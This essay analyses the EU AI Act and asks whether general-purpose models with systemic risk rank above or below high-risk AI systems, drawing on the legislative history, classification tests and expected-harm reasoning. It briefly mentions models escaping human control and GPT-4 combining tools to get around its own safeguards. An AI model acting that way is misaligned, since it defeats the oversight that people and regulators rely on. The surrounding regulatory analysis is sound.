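# Should systemic risk from general-purpose AI rank above or below high-risk AI systems?

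## The two categories and the question of their order

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Apart from the practices it bans, the Act has two categories for AI that could do serious harm. One is for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The other is for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable models of the kind that underlie chatbots like ChatGPT. The Act does not state which category is more serious, and lawyers who have tried to work it out have disagreed.

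The question arises because the AI Act sorts the things it covers into levels of risk. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states the principle in *Risk levels*: the higher the risk, the stricter the rules. The levels are meant to keep duties proportionate, since the Act's definition of an AI system covers both spam filters and the software of surgical robots, and a single set of duties would ask too much of one maker or too little of the other. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) explains that a company first determines whether its product is an AI system and, if it is, finds the product's level, which determines which of the Act's rules apply. A company that picks the wrong level either breaks the law or pays for compliance it didn't owe.

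### Models, systems and those who answer for them

An AI model is the trained component that produces outputs, such as text, scores or predictions. An AI system is the working product that people or organisations use. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system because it adds a chat window. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems, so a single model may be part of a tutoring app, a legal search tool and a product for screening job applicants at the same time.

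The Act also distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use a system in their own work. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's set of answers to common questions, gives the example of a firm that develops a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses it to screen applicants. The firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, there are two providers, one of the model and one of the system, and the Act gives them different duties. Much of the difficulty in ranking the two categories comes from this arrangement, because the Act applies the label "systemic risk" to models and "high-risk" to systems.

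### The risk pyramid

Most people know the Act's levels from a picture of a four-layer pyramid. Euronews (2021) published it on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the law.

The top level of the pyramid is unacceptable risk. The standard example is social scoring by governments, which the law bans. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts CVs. Its provider may sell it only after a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Limited risk covers ordinary chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The base is minimal risk, which includes spam filters, and the Act adds no specific obligations at this level. Mazzini (2021), a Commission official, showed the same scale to an audience of lawyers eight days after the proposal, in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. His version ran from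 "Prohibited" down to "Permitted with no restrictions".

In *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), Theodore Christakis and Theodoros Karathanasis of the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group in Grenoble, argue that the pyramid's height and width represent different things. Height stands for criticality, meaning how much harm something could do, with likelihood and severity judged together. They see a forerunner in the criticality pyramid that the German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body, drew in 2019. Width stands for the number of applications. In 2021 the European Commission was facing complaints that regulation would hold back European AI, and they think it probably intended the broad green base and small red tip to show that most applications would escape new rules, though it did not say so. Gasiola describes the pyramid more simply, as a hierarchy from more risk to less.

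The pyramid has no legal force, and it was already a simplification before anyone asked where general-purpose models belonged in it. Gasiola points out that the Act explicitly defines only one of the pyramid's four levels, high risk; the others are convenient names for groups of rules. The levels can also overlap, even among AI systems. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that a chatbot working inside a high-risk system must meet both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties of the lower level, and Mazzini's slide carried the note "Not mutually exclusive". Gasiola denies that limited risk is a level at all, because its duties apply in parallel with the others.

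### What each category covers

A high-risk AI system is one that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights because of what it is for. The Act puts a system in this class either because it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. Two programs with identical code can therefore fall into different risk levels if one provider sells its program for sorting holiday photographs and the other sells it for identifying suspects in a crowd.

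The systemic-risk category covers models, and only a few of them. Article 3(65), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of ...", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a large effect on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's examples include models that make possible a chemical or biological attack or a sophisticated, large-scale cyberattack, and models that escape human control. The category can apply even if no one intends any of these uses. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities mainly on the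 basis of how much computation went into training it.

The definitions don't place the two categories on a common scale. "High" describes a degree of risk, so readers naturally ask what ranks higher. "Systemic" describes how a harm arises and how far it spreads. In principle, a systemic harm could be larger or smaller than a harm from a given high-risk system, and either more or less likely.

### Why the order is unclear

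In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI by its uses. It did not foresee products like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. At about that time the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, proposed a short new title on general-purpose AI. It would have applied certain high-risk requirements to such systems and left the details to a later act. Others wanted to class general-purpose AI as high-risk outright. Christakis and Karathanasis recount the objection that the proposed law judged applications by their purpose, and most uses of ChatGPT, such as writing a poem, are harmless.

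The negotiators solved the problem of coverage by adding a new category. The term "systemic risk" first appeared in the compromise text of December 2023, where they reserved it for the most powerful general-purpose models and gave the others lighter duties. They did not settle whether the new category ranked above or below high-risk systems. The law's best-known picture, by then more than two years old, did not include it.

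The institutions have since explained the two parts of the law side by side. The Commission published questions and answers when the negotiators reached their deal, and the Flemish enterprise agency reposted them as VLAIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These list four levels of risk for AI systems "as well as" risks specific to general-purpose models. In October 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act*, its public page on the law, still showed the 2021 pyramid under a line about "4 levels of risk for AI systems". The Commission is unlikely to have left the pyramid there by oversight, because it had updated the same page to include a ninth banned practice introduced by the 2026 amendment. Its answers in *Scope and objectives* likewise cover general-purpose models under a separate heading, after the minimal-risk systems.

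Other official accounts follow the same plan. *AI Act* (2025, since updated), from the European Parliament's research service, gives the clearest summary: the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Its diagram of the law puts the pyramid at the side and gives the models a separate chapter. The Bundesnetzagentur says more bluntly that the risk levels apply only to AI systems.

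AI systems are ranked in four risk levels, and general-purpose models are ranked separately in two. The Council of the EU explains that models with systemic risk must meet stricter rules than other general-purpose models. None of these institutions ranks the levels for systems against the levels for models.

Their silence may reflect a considered view that the two categories do not compare, or it may be tact. Christakis and Karathanasis predicted in 2024 that the Commission might leave its risk pyramid unchanged to avoid reopening the dispute over how dangerous general-purpose models are. The Commission has left it unchanged, but it would have done so in either case.

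### The Grenoble article and the three answers

Christakis and Karathanasis published their article on 8 March 2024, five days before the Parliament voted the Act through, so they worked from a provisional text. They thought a fifth layer would fit the logic of the law, and they asked where systemic risk should go in the Commission's pyramid. Their research group had discussed the question at some length, and one view was that systemic risk belongs above high risk and deserves a more alarming colour because its effects could cascade through society. The article does not name who held this view.

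The paper places systemic risk below high risk, as an orange band under a deeper orange one. It bases this order on criticality and on how strict the duties are. It accepts that systemic risk might well belong above or inside high risk in other schemes, and it invites other academics to disagree.

The lower layers of a pyramid are wider, which suggests that they have more members. Yet the Commission believed at the time that only GPT-4, and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. High-risk applications were far more numerous. Christakis and Karathanasis called this an anomaly and made the new layer in their pyramid much thinner than its neighbours to account for it.

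The anomaly shows that the two dimensions of the picture, number and criticality, can give different orders. Systemic-risk models would sit near the tip by number alone, but their place by criticality is in dispute. The count also compares models with applications, even though one model can serve in thousands of applications. The width of the layers therefore cannot settle the order, and any answer has to rest on the harms and the duties.

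Three answers are possible. Systemic risk may rank above high risk, which would put the models concerned just below the banned practices. It may rank below high risk but above limited risk, where the Grenoble article places it. Or there may be no single order, because which category ranks higher may depend on the measure used.

The order of the two categories doesn't affect a company that has to comply with the Act today, because its duties follow from the articles of the law. It matters to people who decide how the law should change and how to enforce it. If stricter rules are supposed to apply to greater risks, the riskier category should carry the heavier duties. Providers of high-risk systems need a conformity assessment and providers of models do not, which someone who ranks systemic risk higher will see as a gap and someone who ranks it lower will see as appropriate.

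The Commission can make some of these decisions without a new law. It can update the compute threshold as technology changes and revise the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Christakis and Karathanasis noted that, even before the Act passed, France seemed to want the threshold raised. Raising it frees some models from the presumption of systemic risk, while a longer Annex III brings more systems under the high-risk rules. Views about which category is more dangerous are relevant to both choices.

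The order also affects where regulators put their effort. National authorities oversee most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and both have limited staff. The EU is also applying its rules for general-purpose models more than two years before those for high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, while the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament's researchers attribute that delay partly to missing technical standards, so it is poor evidence that EU policymakers consider the models more dangerous.

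## How a system or a model enters each category

The AI Act has two tests because a test based on use cannot classify a product that has no particular use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can state its purpose, and a regulator can check that purpose against a list. The developer of a general-purpose model can't state such a purpose because other companies will decide later what to build with it. The EU institutions took from April 2021 to December 2023 to agree on separate tests, and each proposal during that period related general-purpose AI to the high-risk rules differently.

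### From one test to two

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems only by their use. Following EU product-safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer, it put most duties on the provider of the finished system. Suppliers of parts, including pre-trained models, only had to cooperate with that provider. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of models that do one task, such as classifying images. The Commission assumed that a system's provider would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

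In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the law. In mid-2022 the French presidency brought it back under a new title, which extended some of the high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems in high-risk settings. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, kept this extension but left the details to a later implementing act, a more technical kind of EU law. Kutterer thinks the postponement avoided a clash between governments with diverging views. Under this approach, a provider could escape the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its usage policy.

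The Parliament regulated models directly in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. It called them "foundation models", a Stanford University term for large models that others build on. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. These duties would have applied whatever the model's eventual use, yet the Parliament put them in the part of the law on high-risk uses. Kutterer notes this caused inconsistencies.

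The political agreement of 8 December 2023 combined the Council's structure with much of the Parliament's substance, according to Kutterer, who worked from a leaked draft because no official text was public yet. The agreement gave every provider of a general-purpose model duties on documentation and copyright, and gave providers of models with systemic risk further duties. To separate the two groups, the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations and settled on 10^25. The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, so the negotiators had not begun with a shared idea of how many models the systemic-risk category should contain.

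### Whether the negotiators intended a rank

Christakis and Karathanasis suggest that the legislators may have ranked systemic risk below high risk. They cite, among other evidence, the wish to "avoid overregulation" in the debate on general-purpose models. But people who want to avoid overregulation are weighing the burden of rules as well as the danger. Some governments, notably France's, feared that strict rules would hold back European developers. That fear would be a reason for lighter duties even if the models were more dangerous than hiring software.

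The idea of classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk was rejected, but that doesn't establish that systemic risk ranks lower either. The objection was that most uses of ChatGPT are harmless, which doesn't settle how much harm the dangerous uses could do.

The design of the compromise draws more on the EU's laws on technology companies. Kutterer compares the two tiers of model duties with the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that gives all online platforms some duties and very large platforms more. She compares the provider's right to contest with the Digital Markets Act, which lets a company argue that its service is not a "gatekeeper" to the market. The tiered structure ranks advanced models above other models, as it ranks very large platforms above other platforms, but it provides no comparison between a model and a medical device or a credit-scoring system.

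Kutterer describes the new category as an expansion of the law's risk categories that stays within the risk-based approach. She doesn't argue that systemic risk ranks above high risk, though the subtitle of her article, *From "High" to "Systemic" Risk*, might suggest it. The Commission proposals that guided the final deal were not public when she wrote. The public record shows that the negotiators wanted to cover powerful models without burdening every use of them, but not that they agreed, or tried to agree, on how to rank the two categories.

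### The high-risk test

Article 6 of the Act defines how a system becomes high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets the article and gives examples. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, after missing its original deadline of February 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

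A provider that knows its product is an AI system looks first at Article 6(1), which covers products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices. Annex I of the Act lists those laws. Two conditions must both hold:

- the AI system is itself such a product, or its provider intends it as a safety component of one;
- the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, meaning an outside body.

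Software that controls a lift's emergency brake could meet both conditions, but software that chooses the lift's music would fail the first. The draft guidelines affect how broadly each condition applies. A briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, explains that "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, separate from its meaning in product laws. Mondaq's *Article 6 de l'AI Act* reports that the Commission also leans towards a broad reading of the assessment condition, under which strict regulatory control before sale can be enough even if no outside body formally takes part.

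High-risk status under Article 6(1) doesn't always bring the full set of high-risk duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act applies those duties directly to toys and medical devices but leaves cars, aircraft and trains mainly to the laws of each sector. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission must also specify which Article 6(1) systems may have lighter requirements, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026).

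#### Uses listed in Annex III

A system outside these products can still be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and the management of workers;
- access to essential services, including credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
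- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The Annex lists particular uses within each of these areas, so working in one of them is not enough for a system to qualify. For example, the list includes a school's exam-scoring system but not its spam filter.

To determine an AI system's intended purpose, the European Commission looks at the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, contracts, terms of service and technical documents. The intended purpose doesn't include foreseeable misuse, which is a separate concept.

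This reading narrows the gap in the Council's 2022 text. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, and the system will count as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service won't prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For instance, if a company forbids recruitment in its terms but its advertisement shows a recruiter choosing candidates with the system, the system will still count as high-risk.

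According to Arthur Cox's briefing on Mondaq, the draft keeps a system in the category even if a human checks its output, because the check doesn't change the system's purpose. Providers also can't avoid classification by splitting one product into several, because the Commission would assess systems that together shape a decision about a person as a single system. This includes AI agents that coordinate their actions.

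Another company can move a system into the high-risk category after its release. If a training firm adapts a general writing assistant to mark exams, it changes the system's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1).

#### The exemption and the profiling rule

A use in Annex III makes a system presumptively high-risk. Article 6(3) lets the provider rebut the presumption by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

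- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them, is always high-risk and can't be exempted. For example, a tool that only converts CVs into a common format performs a narrow procedural task and could be exempt. But if a tool uses the same CVs to predict how well each applicant would perform, it is profiling them and is high-risk even if it plays only a minor part in the final decision.

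The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3) and must document its reasoning. Christakis and Karathanasis expected many providers to claim the exemption to avoid the cost of those rules. Providers of exempt systems still have some duties, and Mondaq lists registration and monitoring among the subjects of the draft guidelines. The Commission's risk pyramid has no layer for exempt systems, but Gil Gasiola argues that they form their own risk level because the Act gives them a separate set of rules.

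The Act calls for a yearly review of Annex III. The European Commission can also add or remove uses and change the conditions of the exemption through delegated acts, which amend parts of a law without a full legislative process. High-risk status therefore depends on a list the Commission can revise, on how the provider describes its product, and often on the provider's own judgment about whether the exemption applies.

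### The systemic-risk test

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The test compares models with each other and sets no fixed level of danger. The strongest model would therefore meet the definition even if every developer's best model were weak. A leading model would no longer match the most advanced once the whole field improved, even if its own capabilities stayed the same.

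The definition is hard to apply, so Article 51(2) adds the presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, although some accounts of the Act wrongly describe it as a computer's speed in operations per second.

A developer can estimate its total training computation by multiplying the speed of its computers by the time they spent on training. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the 10^25 threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the count includes the initial training run, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, so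 a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting only the largest run.

The negotiators' choice of 10^25 has little scientific basis. Kutterer points to an influential 2023 paper on regulating advanced AI, which offered 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold for models that might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The Act uses a tenth of that figure and refers to "high-impact" capabilities instead, and Kutterer found it unclear whether these are the same as dangerous ones. This matters for ranking the categories because a model could be among the world's most capable without being especially dangerous.

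#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the category by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the number of its users. The Act presumes that a model has high reach in the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

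Carey objects that the Annex doesn't specify whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some, or how much weight each one carries. A model with few parameters and many business users may or may not qualify. This leaves the Commission with wide discretion, especially over models below the compute threshold.

#### The right to contest

A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission without delay. Under Article 52, it can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to accept this argument. Kutterer suggests that the legislators may have included this right because they knew little about the risks unique to such models.

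She also expected providers to use it, because the definitions refer to one another. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. She compared this with the risks OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 and found that smaller models had already shown most of them, including bias, disinformation and false statements. The main new risk was that GPT-4 could combine other tools to get around its own safeguards. A provider could argue that familiar harms aren't "specific" to high-impact capabilities and so don't count, however many people they affect.

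In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object more broadly to treating large-scale manipulation or discrimination as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They also warn that the compute threshold can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that few people use. The high-risk rules partly address the infrastructure concern, because Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure whatever the size of the model. But assessments under those rules cover one system at a time, not what happens when many systems fail together.

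### Whether one status is fixed and the other conditional

Christakis and Karathanasis rank systemic risk below high-risk systems partly because these tests differ. They describe high-risk applications as consistently high-risk, "without conditional considerations", under a clear definition and a robust method. They argue that systemic risk depends on likelihood and conditional use, and may never materialise.

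The legal tests don't support so sharp a contrast. In most Annex III cases the provider can rebut the presumption, as Christakis and Karathanasis acknowledge when they describe the exemption. The two tests have a similar structure:

| | High-risk AI system | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the test | Regulated product or intended purpose | Capabilities compared with the most advanced models |
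| Main presumption | The purpose is a use in Annex III | Training used more than 10^25 operations |
| How a provider contests it | It documents that Article 6(3) applies | It presents arguments to the Commission |
| Who judges the argument first | The provider, under a national authority's supervision | The Commission |
| How the test can change | The Commission amends Annex III or the exemption | The Commission amends the threshold or Annex XIII |

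The systemic-risk presumption is in some ways firmer than the high-risk classification. A provider can decide for itself that Article 6(3) exempts its hiring tool, and an authority may never examine that decision, whereas a provider whose model passes the compute threshold can avoid the systemic-risk classification only by persuading the Commission. A developer can also estimate before training begins whether a model will pass the threshold, while the intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant may depend on how the Commission interprets an advertisement.

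Parts of the high-risk category fit the Grenoble description. The Article 6(3) exemption isn't available for regulated products under Article 6(1), and many Annex III systems can't use it because they profile people. A medical device that meets both product conditions is high-risk, and its provider cannot avoid that status by arguing that the device is unusually safe. The Act lets model providers make that kind of argument. The contrast therefore holds for only some high-risk systems.

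It also confuses certainty about a system's legal category with certainty that the system will cause harm. A person can know that a house lies in an official flood zone without knowing whether it will ever flood. Similarly, a provider can be certain that its exam-scoring system meets the legal test for high-risk even if the system is unlikely to seriously harm any particular student.

A system or a model can enter its category before it has caused any harm. According to Arthur Cox's briefing on Mondaq, the provider classifies its system before sale, and the system can be high-risk even if nobody ever uses it. A model can likewise pass the compute threshold without having caused an accident or helped an attacker. Christakis and Karathanasis say that systemic risks may never materialise. This claim about the probability of harm may be a good reason to rank systemic risk lower, but it needs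 evidence about the harms themselves, which the way models enter the category doesn't provide.

### A yes-or-no test for an uncertain risk

Carey, a legal researcher at Stockholm University, also criticises the systemic-risk test. The Act sorts AI systems into several levels, but it divides general-purpose models only into those that pose systemic risk and those that do not. He argues that this abandons the proportionality at the centre of risk-based law. A model just over the threshold receives the same classification as one far above it.

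The criticism is fair, but the difference from the high-risk test is smaller than he suggests. High-risk status is also yes-or-no, and the category doesn't distinguish by degree between a system that scores exams and one that helps a surgeon operate. The Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models below the threshold, so it has two levels for models, as it has several for systems. Both categories are too coarse to show how dangerous any one member is. Ranking them could at most compare their typical members, and wouldn't settle whether a particular model is more dangerous than a particular system.

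Carey's other argument, which bears more on the ranking, is that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, and regulators had the 2008 crisis to study in detail. Carey argues that the systemic risks of AI models are more speculative and include social effects that are hard to measure, such as the erosion of democratic processes. The legislators could not describe these harms precisely, so they classified models by signs of capability and left much of the substance to later decisions.

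He calls the result institutionalised uncertainty, meaning that the law has made not knowing a stable part of its rules. He compares it to EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape so that stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned the practice because taking only the larger fish left a poorer genetic stock to breed from. The compute threshold could go wrong in a similar way if developers find methods that improve a model without much more training. Carey mentions computation that a model uses while it answers, and Kutterer had already pointed to smaller models that beat larger ones after training on more and better data.

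The threshold creates a presumption about models above it, but the Commission can still designate a model below it under Annex XIII. Carey therefore goes too far in also faulting the threshold for assuming that models below it lack systemic risk. However, designation depends on an official noticing the model and making a case, so a developer just below the threshold has less warning of its status than one just above it.

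If Carey is right that the label stands for uncertainty, it can't show where the category belongs on a scale of criticality, because regulators don't know well how likely or severe the harm is. Some people would rank the models higher out of caution. Christakis and Karathanasis treat doubt about whether the harms will occur as a reason to rank the models lower. Both responses add a view about how to act under uncertainty, which isn't part of the classification test.

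The high-risk category has a related weakness. Carey points out that the Act never defines the concept of "high risk" and identifies such systems only by their function. Ranking systemic risk against high risk therefore means comparing a vaguely defined concept with a list of functions. The Act also puts physical dangers, which engineers can often measure, in the same class as threats to fundamental rights, which they usually can't.

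### The argument from numbers

The size of the categories may seem to offer firmer ground, since the upper layers of the pyramid are smaller.

The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Kutterer explains that the figure was a response to critics who thought the law would overregulate a young market. Two models were thought to have passed the compute threshold for the systemic-risk category in early 2024. According to Carey, there were about twenty-five by 2025, all from private companies. Hacker and colleagues observe that many of the large language models now on the market would qualify.

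The category grew more than tenfold in little over a year, but that growth did not change how dangerous GPT-4 was. The category's size also depends on the threshold the legislators chose. Carey counts sixty-three models at the level of 10^24 operations in December 2024, so lowering the threshold to that level would have made the category at least twice as large. The higher threshold in the 2023 paper would have made it smaller. If smaller categories ranked higher, the Commission could move systemic risk up the pyramid by raising the threshold, even if the models and their uses stayed the same.

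The high-risk estimate is no more stable. The Commission made it before ChatGPT existed and before the negotiators added the Article 6(3) exemption, which takes some systems out of the category. The draft guidelines of 2026 would widen the category by including general-purpose systems whose providers don't consistently rule out high-risk uses. The old percentage is therefore not a reliable basis for calculating the current number of high-risk systems.

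The total harm a category might cause depends partly on how many systems or models it contains. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 high-risk systems with an expected harm of 1 unit each and 25 systemic-risk models with an expected harm of 400 units each. Both categories then have an expected harm of 10,000 units, although a single model is 400 times as dangerous as a single system. A regulator deciding how to divide its staff would care about the totals, but a legislator deciding what to demand of each provider would care more about the expected harm from one system or model, which can't be worked out from the number in the category.

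## Severity and reach: the case for placing systemic risk above

The case for ranking systemic risk above high risk rests on how bad the worst outcome could be and how many people it could reach. A faulty hiring tool harms people who apply to the employers that use it. A fault in a leading general-purpose model could harm the users of every product that runs on it, and an attacker could use the model to harm people who have never used AI. Ranking the two categories requires a measure that applies to both.

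### Criticality in the German scheme

The pyramid's height represents criticality, a measure that comes from Germany. In July 2018 the federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission, with members from science, politics, industry and consumer protection, to advise it on algorithms and AI. The commission delivered its opinion on 23 October 2019, according to *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), a page from the German data protection commissioner (BfDI). That was eighteen months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

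The Data Ethics Commission assesses a system's criticality by asking how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on several things:

- how important the rights and interests at stake are, from privacy to life itself;
- how badly each person suffers, including harm that is hard to express in money;
- how many people suffer;
- how much harm they suffer in total;
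- how much harm society suffers as a whole.

The German commission lists harm to society separately because it "may go well beyond a straightforward summation" of what individuals suffer. The likelihood of harm depends partly on how complex the decision is and what part the algorithm plays in it. A person who only consults the system's output may notice a mistake, but nobody is there to catch it if the system acts on that output itself. The operator's market power can affect both likelihood and severity. This is relevant to general-purpose models because a few companies supply the leading ones.

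The scheme has five levels:

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules |
| 2 | Some | For example transparency duties, a public risk assessment and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, for example, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, for example, a live connection that lets regulators monitor the system constantly |
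| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Two features of this scheme help the case for ranking systemic risk above high-risk systems. First, the German commission wanted lawmakers to use one universally applicable method for judging harm to individuals and to society, so it thought both kinds of harm could be measured on a common scale. Second, it put two levels between the lightest rules and a ban, while the European Commission's pyramid has only one. Christakis and Karathanasis match the pyramid's high-risk layer with the German Level 3, which covers applications with "significant" potential for harm. The pyramid has no equivalent of Level 4, which covers applications too dangerous for ordinary approval but not dangerous enough to ban. Someone who thinks the most capable models belong just below the banned practices could put them in Level 4.

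The German commission assigned levels to applications, not to general-purpose models. It wanted regulators to judge the whole arrangement of people and technology around an algorithm, from the training data to the setting where someone uses it. A general-purpose model is used in thousands of settings, so to give it a level of its own, a regulator would have to add up or average the harm across them. The commission's scheme includes no method for doing so.

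### Risk as probability times severity

The AI Act has a similar starting point. Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

R = p × s

Here p is the probability that a particular harm occurs within a set period, such as a year, and s is its severity, meaning the total harm if it occurs. If n people each suffer h units of harm, then s = n × h. R is the expected harm, meaning the average harm per year over a very long run of years. When a product could cause several harms, R is the sum of p × s for each harm.

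The Act doesn't say that "combination" means multiplying probability by severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examine the alternatives in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* and find that expected harm can be small even for a catastrophe, if its probability is tiny. A regulator who looked only at expected harm might put such a catastrophe at the bottom of the scale with spam filters. They describe a "severity-first" method that avoids this, in which the regulator sorts products by the severity of the harm they could cause, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for the products above it. A "probability-first" method reverses the steps and can select different products.

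One argument for ranking systemic risk higher is that the Act already puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using facial recognition or other biometrics to identify people in public places in real time, no matter how often such systems cause harm. Similarly, Annex III lists uses with potentially severe effects, and probability is considered later, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

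Gasiola and colleagues make this argument about AI systems, not general-purpose models. But the definition in Article 3(2) isn't limited to systems, and Hacker and colleagues use it to interpret systemic risk. If regulators also ranked models by severity first, the models would probably rank above most high-risk systems, because few of those systems could contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people. The method still needs a minimum probability to be useful. People can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any technology, so ranking by the worst imaginable outcome would put nearly everything at the top.

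The European Commission already has to make such comparisons. Before it adds a use to Annex III, it must find that the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

### One model against one system, and against thousands

Suppose, for illustration, that a high-risk system has a 2% chance each year of harming 10,000 people by one unit each. Its severity is 10,000 units, and its expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units a year. A general-purpose model that could harm 10 million people by one unit each has the same expected harm if its yearly probability is 200 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Because the model reaches 1,000 times as many people, it carries the same risk even if it is 1,000 times less likely to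 cause harm.

The result changes when one model is compared with a whole category of high-risk systems. If there are 5,000 such systems, their expected harm is 5,000 × 200 = 1 million units a year. One model matches that figure only if its yearly probability is 10%. If there are 25 such models, roughly the number Carey counted in 2025, together they match it if each has a yearly probability of 0.4%.

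| Comparison | Expected harm from the systems, per year | Probability at which each model matches it |
|---|---|---|
| One model and one system | 200 units | 0.002% |
| One model and 5,000 systems | 1,000,000 units | 10% |
| 25 models and 5,000 systems | 1,000,000 units | 0.4% |

A model with a yearly probability of 0.1% would therefore rank far above any single system in the example, although all 25 models together would rank below all 5,000 systems. Supporters of placing systemic risk above can reply that criticality, as the German commission used the term, is a property of an application and not of a category, so height in the pyramid should depend on comparing one model with one system. That reply is persuasive about the pyramid, but it doesn't show which category causes more harm in total.

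The example also assumes that everyone suffers equally. If the model's victims die while the system's victims lose a job opportunity, and a death counts as 100 units, the break-even probability for one model against one system falls to 0.00002%. But high-risk systems such as medical-device software can also kill. Since death is the worst harm a person can suffer in either category, models differ more clearly from systems in how many people they could affect than in how severely.

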